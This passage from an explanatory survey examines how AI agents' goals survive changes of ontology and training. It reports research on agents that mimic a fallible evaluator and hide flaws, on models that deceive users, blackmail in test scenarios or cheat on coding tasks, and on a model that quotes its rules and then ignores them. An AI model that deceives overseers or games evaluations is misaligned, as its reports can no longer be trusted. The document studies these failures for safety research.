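Let λ̂ and ε̂ be the corresponding functions in another ontology, such as the AI system's. A linear ontology translation Ψ computes each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the new ones, so that Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every trajectory ξ. The translation is "belief-compatible" if it also turns ε̂ into ε. Anything the person could value, and any feedback they could give, then has an exact counterpart in the new features. The person's likes R become ΨᵀR, where Ψᵀ is Ψ's table of weights with rows and columns swapped, and every trajectory keeps its old value.

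Lang and Forré prove that one can then infer the person's values without knowing which features the person uses. A richer ontology may leave more ambiguity, because more rewards may fit the same feedback. If the feedback removes that ambiguity, the inferred values are exactly right.

In the crate room, the old ontology has the feature "crate in the corner", and the new one has twenty features, one for each brick in the corner. A translation that gives each brick a weight of one twentieth preserves the value of every trajectory in which the bricks move together, but so does a translation that gives all the weight to the seventh brick. The two translations differ only on loose piles, so the definition could rule one out only if λ already assigned a loose pile some strength for "crate in the corner". Lang and Forré assume that λ covers every trajectory, and so they assume the answer that Armstrong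 says is missing.

The restriction to weighted sums also rules out some translations of the goal. For example, a rule that gives reward only when all twenty bricks are in the corner is not a weighted sum of the twenty features, so no linear translation can produce it unless the new ontology has a separate feature for a complete pile.

Where the old ontology covers the case, the framework can recover the right goal from mistaken feedback, as long as somebody knows what the labeller believed. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but overlooks a vulnerability in one valid block. If the person never notices a vulnerability, their ratings are compatible with a reward for vulnerabilities. Adding a valid block with a vulnerability that the person notices resolves this. The difference between their ratings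 of this block and the misjudged one shows how much they dislike a vulnerability, and that value can then be applied to the misjudged block.

### Keeping the examples

A commenter rejected Armstrong's suggestion that ontological crises are the same problem as failures outside the training environment. The commenter argued that an agent could keep its labelled examples and use them to redefine the concept whenever its model changes. The features it cared about would still exist in the new model, but as different computations. Failures outside the training environment, by contrast, can come from limits on extrapolation, which only more data would help with.

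The proposal works well for part of the crate problem. Suppose the robot has kept 500 camera images, 60 of which are labeled "crate in the corner". After it comes to believe in bricks, it can work out where every brick was in each image. All twenty bricks were in the corner in all 60 images, so the robot knows that this arrangement is good, and its reward function no longer lacks an input. The temperature agent could do the same with records of past readings. Both agents have to keep the original records, because labels attached only to states of the old model would be as useless as the old reward function.

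But none of the 500 images shows a pile with twelve bricks in the corner, and no stored example would contain carbon-13. The commenter's proposal lets an agent find its old cases in the new model, and an experimenter could score the matches against the original labels. The proposal does not help with cases the old model never distinguished. Another commenter proposed that an agent adopt a new mapping only once it agrees with the old one on questions of value. This has the same limitation, because both rules about carbon-13 would pass that test.

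### An answer that the trainers cannot check

Stored labels are also ambiguous about what they label. If a person labelled the images by looking at a screen, the labels fit "the crate is in the corner" and "a person looking at the screen would say the crate is in the corner" equally well. This is an instance of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its trainers cannot observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee success.

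In one example, an agent learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. The training code is simple enough that the engineer always labels it correctly. Later the agent sees code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest agent would report the flaws, while an "evaluation simulator", which predicts the engineer's verdict, would call the code correct. During training, both would have given the same answers and earned the same reward.

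Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one that the agent's own model makes most probable. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best policy however the probabilities in its environment shift. The trainers can reward only what they can observe. From this they prove two theorems:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn the pattern, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
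- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator.

The result about learnable mistakes applies when, for example, an engineer always overlooks the same kind of memory error. The agent gets more reward for approving that error than for reporting it, so an honest agent no longer gets the most reward.

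When the evaluator is perfect during training, the theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the training method is indifferent. If training cannot separate two agents and the method has no tendency towards either, it may produce either one. Real training methods do have tendencies. The one used in CoinRun favoured the end of the level, but another might favour honesty just as strongly. The theorem rules out certainty based on behaviour alone, but it allows a method that produces honest agents nearly every time. It also allows one that gets extra feedback by examining the agent's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a research direction.

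The code either works or does not, so a right answer exists and the problem is access to it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They make these assumptions to set aside mismatched ontologies, and they leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Their result therefore shows that trainers may fail to get an agent to use the right concept even when its ontology matches theirs, but it does not show that a goal lacks a correct translation after an ontological crisis.

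Toy models are well suited to studying this problem because the experimenter built the crate room and can see where the crate is. The experimenter can show a simulated evaluator only the camera image, then check whether the agent learned to report the crate's actual location or what the camera shows.

### Extending a concept without further help

A more ambitious argument, published on the LessWrong forum, concerns "automated ontology identification". This procedure would take a predictive model and a limited set of easy cases that people have labelled, and produce a reporter that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The reporter must be safe, meaning it never answers yes when the truth is no. It must also generalise, meaning it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

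If such a procedure existed, it could be run repeatedly. Any yes it gave to a new case would be certain to be right, so that case could be added to the labelled examples and the larger set used to find another. If each round could find a predictive model with the necessary information, the process could continue until it had answered every case correctly. A few labels from simple situations would then determine how to apply the concept in situations nobody had imagined.

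The argument's proponents find this implausible because people extend their concepts partly according to what they value. They imagine a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ looks normal, but the molecules in the dog's body now have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth, and it starves. Doing the same to a diamond would be harmless. A good predictive model could foresee the starvation, but the reporter would need to know what people want for their dogs to see that it matters to the question "is the dog healthy?", and the easy examples don't include that information.

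Several commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that repetition cannot create information, so if the labels and the model are enough to settle every case, a single good inference could settle them too. The proponents agreed, but said they were asking how much information the labels contain. Another commenter showed that endless progress can be trivial. A program that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology could improve each round by ignoring one more blank space at the end of the text, and so handle new cases forever without learning anything more about astrology.

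Perfect safety is also a demanding standard. If each round had an independent 99 per cent chance of being error-free, there would be only about a 37 per cent chance that a hundred rounds were all error-free.

A more serious problem is that the argument begins with questions that have an objective answer in every case considered, but its absurd conclusion comes from cases such as the mirrored dog, where the answer seems to depend on our purposes. A reporter that is always right would not need to know our values if we left those cases out, but if we include them, there may be no true answer for the safety condition to refer to.

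The proponents acknowledge that they have no formal proof. If they are right, no automatic procedure can extend a concept beyond a finite set of easy labels and guarantee that the result is safe. Ordinary machine learning would still be possible, since it offers no such guarantee. People could also study an unfamiliar model piece by piece and decide for themselves how their concepts apply to it.

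One commenter suggested allowing a third answer, "ambiguous", and having the agent aim only for outcomes that are clearly good. The diamond maker could then use only carbon-12, which is valuable under both rules, and avoid carbon-13. This policy is sensible while clear cases are available, although someone who knew nothing about the handedness of molecules would have thought the mirrored dog was a clear case. The policy is less helpful to an agent that has just replaced its whole physics, because every outcome is ambiguous until the agent has found some of its old cases in the new model, and until then it will do nothing.

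## Does it matter that the experimenter, and not the agent, changes the model?

In all the experiments so far, the experimenter made the change. De Blanc wrote out the second corridor by hand, Fu and colleagues moved a wall, and Langosco and colleagues moved a coin. In the case that worries people, an agent finds evidence against its own model, builds a better one, decides when to start relying on it, and perhaps decides what its goal now means. The agents in these experiments never had to make either decision.

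In an informal typology of ontological crises posted on LessWrong in October 2011, Stuart Armstrong judged it very unlikely that an agent would find its new world incomprehensible, since the new model comes from the agent's own observations and deductions. An experimenter can easily cause this failure by putting an agent somewhere its skills don't apply, but we would learn little from it about an agent that understands its new world well and may want the wrong things there. Armstrong considered the danger greatest when the new utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because the agent would still be competent and the change would be hard for people to notice.

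### Changing an ontology as an action

An agent that can rewrite itself can treat a change of ontology as one more action to evaluate. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study such agents in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Sarah Constantin's essay *What's a good ontology?* (2015) applies the idea to concepts. The agent uses its current model to predict how it would behave after adding or dropping a concept, and judges the results by its current values. Constantin compares this to being offered a pill that would turn you into a sociopath. You would be happy after taking it, but you refuse because you don't currently want to become one.

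Constantin thinks that changing an ontology generally changes values too, since nobody can want to explore other planets before learning that they exist. Judging by current values therefore allows only changes compatible with those values. A follow-up, *Extension & Universality* (2015), suggests a more specific condition, that the agent's best choices should be the same as before once we translate everything back into the old ontology. It leaves the exact statement of this condition for later.

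The corridor agent that wants to reach the right-hand end meets this condition, because its best policy is to keep stepping right whether the corridor has four cells or five. But this gives it little reason to change its mind. If it is certain that there are four cells, it predicts that believing in five would make no difference to its success. The new ontology will seem worth adopting only if the agent already thinks it might be true and has values that cover that possibility.

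De Blanc suggests supplying those values in advance. The programmer writes a utility function for one ontology, and software translates it to a family of other ontologies before anyone turns the agent on. The agent can then move between these ontologies as evidence comes in, without reinterpreting its goal. This prevents a crisis within the family but does not help with an ontology the programmer never anticipated.

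*Extension & Universality* gives the example of a statistical model that predicts students' scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Adding a variable improves the model if it reduces the squared errors. We can apply that measure to both versions of the model because it compares predicted scores with actual ones, whichever variables the model uses. The robot in the crate room has no such neutral measure, because its goal refers to the crate, which its new model leaves out.

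When twelve of the twenty loose bricks are in the corner, the robot's three candidate rules ("all of them", "most of them" and "a twentieth for each") give rewards of 0, 1 and 0.6. If the robot chooses the rule that gives the most reward, it will pick "most of them" and leave the other eight. Nothing in the old goal favors or rules out this choice. When an experimenter supplies the translation, the agent cannot choose an interpretation that is easy to satisfy, so the experiment cannot show whether it would.

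### One problem or two?

In January 2016 Armstrong suggested that ontological crises and misbehaviour outside the training environment might be the same problem. In both cases, the regular features the agent relied on are missing, either because they turn out to be very different from what it thought or because the environment has changed. If both errors are just imperfect extrapolation from partial training data, as Armstrong put it, it hardly matters who makes the change, because the agent has the same limited data either way.

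Some cases are hard to classify. A commenter described an AI that grows up in a simulation and later realises that its universe is a pattern of data on a computer elsewhere. We could call this a new environment or a new understanding of the old one.

De Blanc's closing remarks also support Armstrong's view. He suggests replacing the two models with a single one that gives utilities for only some of its states, and having the agent generalise to the rest. Described this way, the problem is one of extrapolation, much like the one in CoinRun, and involves no change of ontology.

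The commenter who proposed keeping labelled examples pointed out one difference, which is that the examples would help only in an ontological crisis. Another is that the CoinRun network receives an unfamiliar image and produces an action without comparing possible interpretations of its goal and choosing one. Armstrong seems to be right that both problems come from limited data, but an agent that revises its own model may also influence how the resulting ambiguity is settled.

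In a later discussion of Armstrong's work on model splintering, a commenter first took the topic to be crises inside a machine-learning system as it learns or improves itself, but came to think that Armstrong was mainly interested in shifts in what humans mean by their goals. For example, people may start to disagree about what a moral word they have long used really means, and an agent that serves them then has to find this out and decide what to do. Such a change comes from outside the agent, so an experimenter could imitate it fairly well by changing the labels partway through training. The complaint about imposed changes therefore applies only to crises that begin inside the agent.

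The same commenter pointed out that machine learning already has many measures of uncertainty, along with simple responses such as asking a supervisor, slowing down or avoiding part of the state space. But these measures probably won't detect every bad situation. For example, the CoinRun agent that could ask an expert for help mostly asked after it had already passed the coin. Armstrong was most interested in what an agent could do by itself when it suspects that its situation is no longer familiar, ideally without anybody turning it off.

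### Keeping the old ontology

A commenter on the 2011 typology argued that some agents would never change their ontology. If the designers write an agent's utility function and its prior (its initial probabilities for how the world might be) in the same ontology, the agent cannot abandon that ontology. It will either become increasingly confused or, if the prior is flexible enough, use the old concepts to model new facts. The utility function still applies, but it may no longer correspond to reality in the way the designers intended.

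Both outcomes can occur in the corridor. Suppose the corridor has five cells, but the agent can only consider four and believes that one step in a hundred fails. It starts at the left-hand end, which its sensor recognises, and steps right three times. It expects to see the right-hand end but sees a middle cell, so it concludes with over 99 per cent confidence that one step failed and that it is in cell 3, when it is actually in cell 4.

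This mistake is harmless if the agent wants the right-hand end, because it takes one more step and arrives. The mistake matters if the agent wants the third cell, because it identifies the new third cell as its target after two steps and the new fourth cell after three. Its failed steps also become harder to explain. Under the old model, a crossing that takes exactly one extra step in this way has a probability of about 2 per cent, so ten in a row have a probability below one in 10¹⁷.

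With a more flexible prior, the agent could explain the extra step by a hidden switch in one of the four cells. A step right from that cell flips the switch the first time and moves the agent on the second, and stepping left does the reverse. This is really a fifth cell under another name, and it makes the agent's predictions perfect. But the switch could be in cell 2 or in cell 3, and the agent's observations would be the same. For an agent that wants to be in old cell 3, the two versions give the five real cells different values:

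| | new cell 1 | new cell 2 | new cell 3 | new cell 4 | new cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch in cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| switch in cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's method gave the new third cell a value of about a half, roughly the average of the two. So the agent can keep its ontology and utility function and still face the same ambiguity, now hidden in the choice of where to put the switch.

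A commenter on Armstrong's 2016 post proposed anchoring an agent to its original ontology. The agent could build any models it needed for prediction, but could assign value only in terms of its original concepts. In the corridor, it would predict with five cells and then work out which of the four old cells corresponds to its position. That requires a map from new states to old ones, which is what de Blanc's φ is. Anchoring therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as de Blanc's method, since the right-hand end has a clear counterpart among the old cells but the third cell does not.

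The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* simplifies the diamond case. Its agent has unlimited computing power, meets no other agents like itself, and has a goal that seems easy to define. Suppose the designers treated carbon atoms as basic and the agent then encounters nuclear physics. Even if it can't leave its old ontology, it can still account for some of the new facts. For example, when radioactive carbon turns into nitrogen, the agent can record that one kind of atom sometimes changes into another, and its goal still counts the carbon atoms that remain.

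Carbon-13 remains undecided, though, even for an anchored agent that understands nuclear physics perfectly, because the designers' concept of carbon never distinguished between isotopes.

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai thinks people do something similar to anchoring. They keep their ontologies and utility functions unchanged but add rules of thumb for using new physics in limited circumstances. This lets them benefit from physics without deciding exactly which patterns of particle movements count as pain or pleasure. Wei Dai calls this rather clever, but believes fully confronting the crisis would require translating our utility functions into the new model, which we have little idea how to do.

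### From two dimensions to three

The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, such as seeing red for the first time. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024), by Paul, Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, simulates a change of this kind in a setting borrowed from Edwin Abbott's *Flatland*, a story about a two-dimensional world.

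Their agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid and has to identify which of four rectangles is there. Its field of view has only five segments, each of which registers whether the object is there, so the agent has to look from several positions. It loses 0.1 for each move or turn. It gets a single guess, gaining 2,000 if it is correct and losing 1,000 if it is wrong. A planning program computes the agent's policy, and the researchers measured learning by the program's running time.

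They then changed the world in one of two ways. Either the agent could now jump out of the plane and look down at the object, or the plane grew to 12 × 12. In each new world, they compared an agent that began with its old policy and an agent that began with a scrambled version of it. These are the average times over 1,000 runs:

| New world | Old policy | Scrambled policy |
|---|---|---|
| third dimension | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |
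| larger plane | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |

The old policy reduced learning time by almost 90% on the larger plane but gave no detectable advantage in three dimensions. Ongchoco and colleagues take this as the signature of a transformative experience. However, the three-dimensional task is much easier, since the agent only has to jump up and look down. The old policy may not save much time on a task that takes seven seconds to learn without it. A separate comparison gives their interpretation some support. They measured how much the agent's choice of actions changed, giving more weight to places it visited often, and found about six times as much change in three dimensions as on the larger plane.

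The experiment is less relevant to ontological crises than it first appears. The simulation's flat world already had a second layer that the agent could not reach, so giving the agent a third dimension did not change the number of states. Enlarging the plane increased that number. Under the strict definition, the larger plane is therefore closer to a change of ontology, while the third dimension mainly changed what the agent could do and see. The agent had to identify the rectangle in both worlds, so it needed a new policy but never had to reinterpret its goal.

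Ongchoco and colleagues acknowledge that their agent was "effectively dropped into a new world", whereas people can sometimes prepare for a major change. They write that to study preparation, the framework would need a "meta-model" that decides when to relearn and replace a policy. Their experiment did not include one.

### Cutting down the last tree

An agent can also cause the change itself. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to chop trees on a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten of them. Each tree it chops gives a reward of 1 and disappears. If n trees remain and n is below ten, the probability that a new tree appears at the next step is

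r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

This is about 29 per cent with nine trees left, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none, so the best policy is to chop fewer trees when they are scarce.

The agent learned continuously, without a separate test phase, while acting in 256 copies of the grid. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, its reward rose and the trees became scarcer, until most grids had none. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when only a few remained, and the forest recovered. By the end of training, it chopped mostly when there were at least seven trees. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and the forest never recovered.

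Shah and colleagues treat the agent's past experience as its training data and its present situation as the test. Until its reward peaked, getting better at chopping had always increased that reward, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The agent then became good enough at chopping to create a situation in which those goals differ. This partly supports Armstrong's suggestion, because the agent failed to extrapolate even though nobody else had altered its environment.

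One reader objected that the agent had lacked foresight. A simple learner can discover the effects of deforestation only by causing it, and this one did learn from its mistake. The objection matters because Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of pursuing the intended goal. They list the relevant skill as chopping trees at a given speed, which would mean the agent could have slowed down, but it is less clear that it could have known when to do so.

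In either case, the change affected the forest, not the agent's ontology. Throughout, the agent received the same kind of image of trees and empty squares, and a chopped tree was worth 1.

### Left and right reversed

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, tested whether a very simple system could replace a learned behaviour that had stopped working. The system is a simulated body in a virtual Petri dish. A controller with twenty parameters steers the body, using signals that include the direction of some food. The controller receives no reward, but its limited lifetime runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When that lifetime runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body, so controllers that stay near food tend to leave more descendants.

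Each condition had 2,048 parallel lineages and three runs with different random seeds. After selection, the populations spent 68 to 86 per cent of their time near the food, compared with 40.5 per cent for the best constant push, which used no sensor information.

Halfway through a run of 100 lifetimes, Shkolnikov reversed the left–right signal for the food's direction. Populations that could no longer adapt steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. Those that could still mutate and pass on the size of their mutations recovered to above 40.5 per cent in all three runs. Their typical response to the food signal changed sign, which suggests they had learned the reversed mapping.

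In another test, Shkolnikov kept the sensor the same and moved the food to a different source. The adapting populations then spent 80, 54 and 72 per cent of their time near the food, compared with 43, 17 and 20 per cent for frozen ones.

These results show that the populations can adapt, but three runs are too few to compare methods of adaptation reliably. The populations changed through selection among controllers, and no individual controller revised itself or had an explicit goal to reinterpret. Reversing the sensor is like painting the crate blue in the crate room example, because it changes the observations. Staying near food prolonged a controller's life both before and after the reversal, so selection had a fixed standard for finding a better mapping, which an agent in an ontological crisis lacks.

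Shkolnikov describes the result as a change in behaviour "rather than alignment erosion itself". Alignment erosion here means that continued adaptation gradually removes behaviour that had satisfied a safety constraint. According to Shkolnikov, the mechanism implies this risk, but the experiment did not test it.

### Choosing a model and a goal together

No agent in these experiments chooses a new ontology and then reinterprets a goal it already holds. *What's a good ontology?* called in 2015 for toy studies of when an agent should want a major change of ontology, and described de Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt. The later experiments instead examine relearning after a change, or changes that an agent causes in its surroundings.

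The choice of model can affect the agent's goal even when it doesn't affect its predictions. In its model of the corridor, the agent can put the hidden switch in cell 2 or cell 3 and predict its observations equally well, but where it puts the switch determines whether it values the new third cell. If the agent makes this choice instead of the experimenter, it chooses part of its own goal.

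## Do results from small agents hold for large models?

The agents in these experiments are far smaller than today's language models, and most were trained only once, on a single task. A large model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, then to complete tasks for reward, and a goal it picks up in one stage may not survive the next. Two studies from 2026 examined what survives, one using agents with 4.8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the other using a commercial-sized reasoning model. Their results seem at first to disagree.

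### One goal after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to walk to an object in an eight-by-eight maze, with a new maze for every episode. There were twelve possible goal objects, each black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young first trained twelve agents on one goal each. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

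Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects and counted how often each agent reached each object first. An extra colour and two extra shapes that had never been goals brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs, and every agent had 100 attempts at each pair. These agents had never had to choose between objects in training, so their choices might have been inconsistent. To test this, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which rates chess players. Each object gets a score for each agent, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will pick one object over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the rest. That figure leaves out near-ties and covers a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which trained with a distracting second object in the maze. The result suggests that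 each agent had a fairly consistent order of preference.

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the most influence. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the walls of the maze were black too.

Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the first interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more after the second stage but never came to value crosses much.

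### Ten numbers in place of 4.8 million

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young wrote a small simulation of how training changes what an agent values. They call the method latent policy gradients. It describes each object by a list φ of ten 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each colour or shape the object has. Ten other numbers, w, summarise the agent. The value the agent places on an object is

v = φ · S w

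where S is a ten-by-ten table that all agents share. It controls how strongly training on one feature raises or lowers the value of every feature.

The simulation starts with a maze that contains only the goal. The agent either reaches it, with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ), or wanders until time runs out. Training then adjusts w in a hundred small steps, each of which increases

J = p + τ h(p)

h(p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is and is largest when p is one half, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The adjustments fade to zero once v reaches 1/τ. Any second stage starts with the final w from the first. To predict a choice between objects a and b, the method weights each by e raised to the power of its value, gives "neither" a weight of 1, and scales the three weights to sum to 1.

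The predictions depend on S, τ and the starting value of w, which total 57 numbers. Brown and Young tuned these to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions and the real agents' choices.

Their fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops when the goal has a value of about 1.43, at which point the simulated agent reaches it 81 per cent of the time. Putting the rest of their fitted numbers into the formula gives these values for three objects:

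| | before training | after red cross only | after red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| red diamond | −1.76 | −0.94 | 1.86 |
| blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 | −0.79 |

In the middle column, shape outweighs colour, since the blue cross ends up well above the red diamond. In the last column, training on the red diamond has already raised the red cross to −0.04, because both are red. The second stage therefore has to raise the red cross only about half as far, and it stops when the red cross reaches 1.43, before crosses in general have gained much. The red diamond is absent from the second set of mazes, so its value is never lowered, and it gains a little more from being red. The simulated agent would still choose its old goal over its new one, by about three to two.

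A similar effect in animals is called blocking. An animal that already expects food when it hears a bell learns little about a light added later. Brown and Young took inspiration from a standard model of this kind of learning.

The method predicts well given that it uses only 57 numbers. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. Fitting separate scores to each agent's actual choices takes 7,152 numbers and reduces the error to 0.092, so the method achieves nearly four-fifths of the possible improvement over the uniform guess. It identified the preferred object in 88 per cent of pairs with a clear preference, or 79 per cent excluding runs that reached neither object. A version fitted only to one-stage agents still predicted two-stage agents fairly well, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378 for the uniform guess.

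One comparison, though, fits poorly with the claim that order matters. A variant that treats the two stages as simultaneous did almost as well, with an error of 0.153, while a variant that uses only the last goal did much worse, at 0.204. Having once had another goal clearly matters, but which goal came first seems to make little difference except when the two share a feature.

All these results come from one network design and one training algorithm, with a single run per agent. The mazes also look the same before and after transfer, so these agents never have to describe their world in new terms.

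### Documents about well-behaved machines

The larger study grew out of *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made about 1 per cent of the text synthetic documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave the models short scenarios with one good and one bad option. An ordinary model chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the extra documents. After both models had identical further training in chat and safety, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the figures were 34 and 9 per cent.

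In March 2026 came OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. "Midtraining" is an extra course of reading between the model's general training on text and the later stages. The researchers made three versions of the model:

- one read 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, or about 340 million tokens (word fragments)
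- one read the same number about AI systems behaving badly
- one skipped the extra reading

The researchers then trained all three versions to reason, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. They left out safety training so that it could not hide or exaggerate the documents' effect. Afterwards, the three versions did about equally well on science and programming tests.

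The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios, which closely resemble the documents, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the differences mostly disappeared. The version trained on documents about good behaviour and the version trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same on five. The "good" version did better on a blackmail test, and the "bad" version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the version trained without the extra documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may simply make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. When the model worked as an agent, with chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three versions'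 average scores did not differ significantly.

### Why both results can be right

The effects of early training persisted in the mazes but mostly disappeared in the reasoning model. We can't attribute this difference to size, because almost everything else differed too.

The maze agents learned their first goal from reward over 3 million steps, half of their training. The reasoning model's documents were a short addition to a very large amount of earlier text, and reading about how other AI systems behave is a less direct way to acquire a goal than earning reward for pursuing it. Brown and Young also tested their agents in the same sort of maze, with objects made of mostly familiar features. The nearest equivalent for the reasoning model is the multiple-choice scenarios, where the effect of the documents persisted. Nobody tested whether a maze agent's preference for diamonds would carry over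 to a different game.

The later training may matter more than any of this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents can have a lasting effect on a commercial model. Training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its model Claude should behave cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs with one of Anthropic's smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code.

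### The same ambiguity at 110 billion parameters

A better comparison would keep the design of the small experiments and change the size of the model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) comes close, using language models of 4 to 110 billion parameters. The model plays a clerk in an invented world who assigns crews to trading voyages. It could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ignores cost and selects a crew based on its skills and how little work it has had. One of these rules corresponds to the coin in CoinRun, and the other to the end of the level.

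One copy of the largest model trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another trained on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter's choice was always also the cheapest crew. In tests where the two differed, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Even in a model more than 20,000 times the size of the maze agents, the earlier text determined which goal each copy learned from the same ambiguous examples.

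Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The copy that had read about the charter now followed it only 13 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of examples instead favoured the charter, profit-seeking in the other copy fell from 92 to 46 per cent. CoinRun agents had been about as sensitive to a few clear cases, but those cases favoured the goal the designers wanted. Here a few cases could just as easily favour a different goal, which is worrying for anyone whose training data contains a few mistakes.

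The type of later training mattered too. In a 26-billion-parameter model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control when the later training was imitation, but by only 8 points when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. That fits OpenAI's result. A version that reasoned before answering often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

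The documents had no effect on the model with 4 billion parameters, however many it was given, but they did affect the models with 12, 27 and 110 billion. A researcher who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that such documents have no effect on a model's goals. Most of these conditions were run only once, so small differences between the larger models mean little.

### Would a stronger model think in our concepts?

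In the clerk experiment, the crews, prices and rules mean the same thing throughout. For an ontological crisis, we also need to know what concepts a model will have after it revises its picture of the world. If capable models tend to end up with human concepts, a goal that people state in their own terms will usually have a counterpart in the revised picture, but it may have none if the models move away from those concepts.

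The optimistic case comes from a debate in *Dialogue* between davidad and Alfour, who both work on AI safety. It relies on "natural abstractions", concepts that very different learners would all arrive at because the world is built that way. Davidad argues that language models somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 grasped the natural abstraction of what it is to be good. Davidad suggests this happened because the most efficient way to become skilled at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. On this view, a model could have been capable without understanding morality, but in practice the two come together, and alignment is much easier than davidad once thought.

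Davidad accepts that current models still often deceive their users. He compares them to a student who understands differentiation but still gets exam questions wrong. Such a student makes different mistakes from one who doesn't understand it, and improves faster with practice. He blames much of the deception on reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which he thinks leads models to treat coding as an activity where morality does not apply.

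Gabriel Alfour replies that no human or machine has found such an abstraction. If being good were like computing integrals, Alfour would expect a canonical definition by now, and whole classes of moral problem with agreed solutions. davidad points out that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. Alfour also finds that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how a question is worded, and distrusts opinions that people form over hundreds of hours of talking to models, because the conversations change the person too. This is a serious difficulty for the optimistic case because, by davidad's own account, question-and-answer tests do not capture the abstraction at all and experienced users are the best judges of it, so the claim is hard for anyone else to check.

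A commenter on the debate raised the separate problem that a model may learn what "good" means without pursuing it. The clerk that quotes the charter and then hires the cheapest crew may be a small example.

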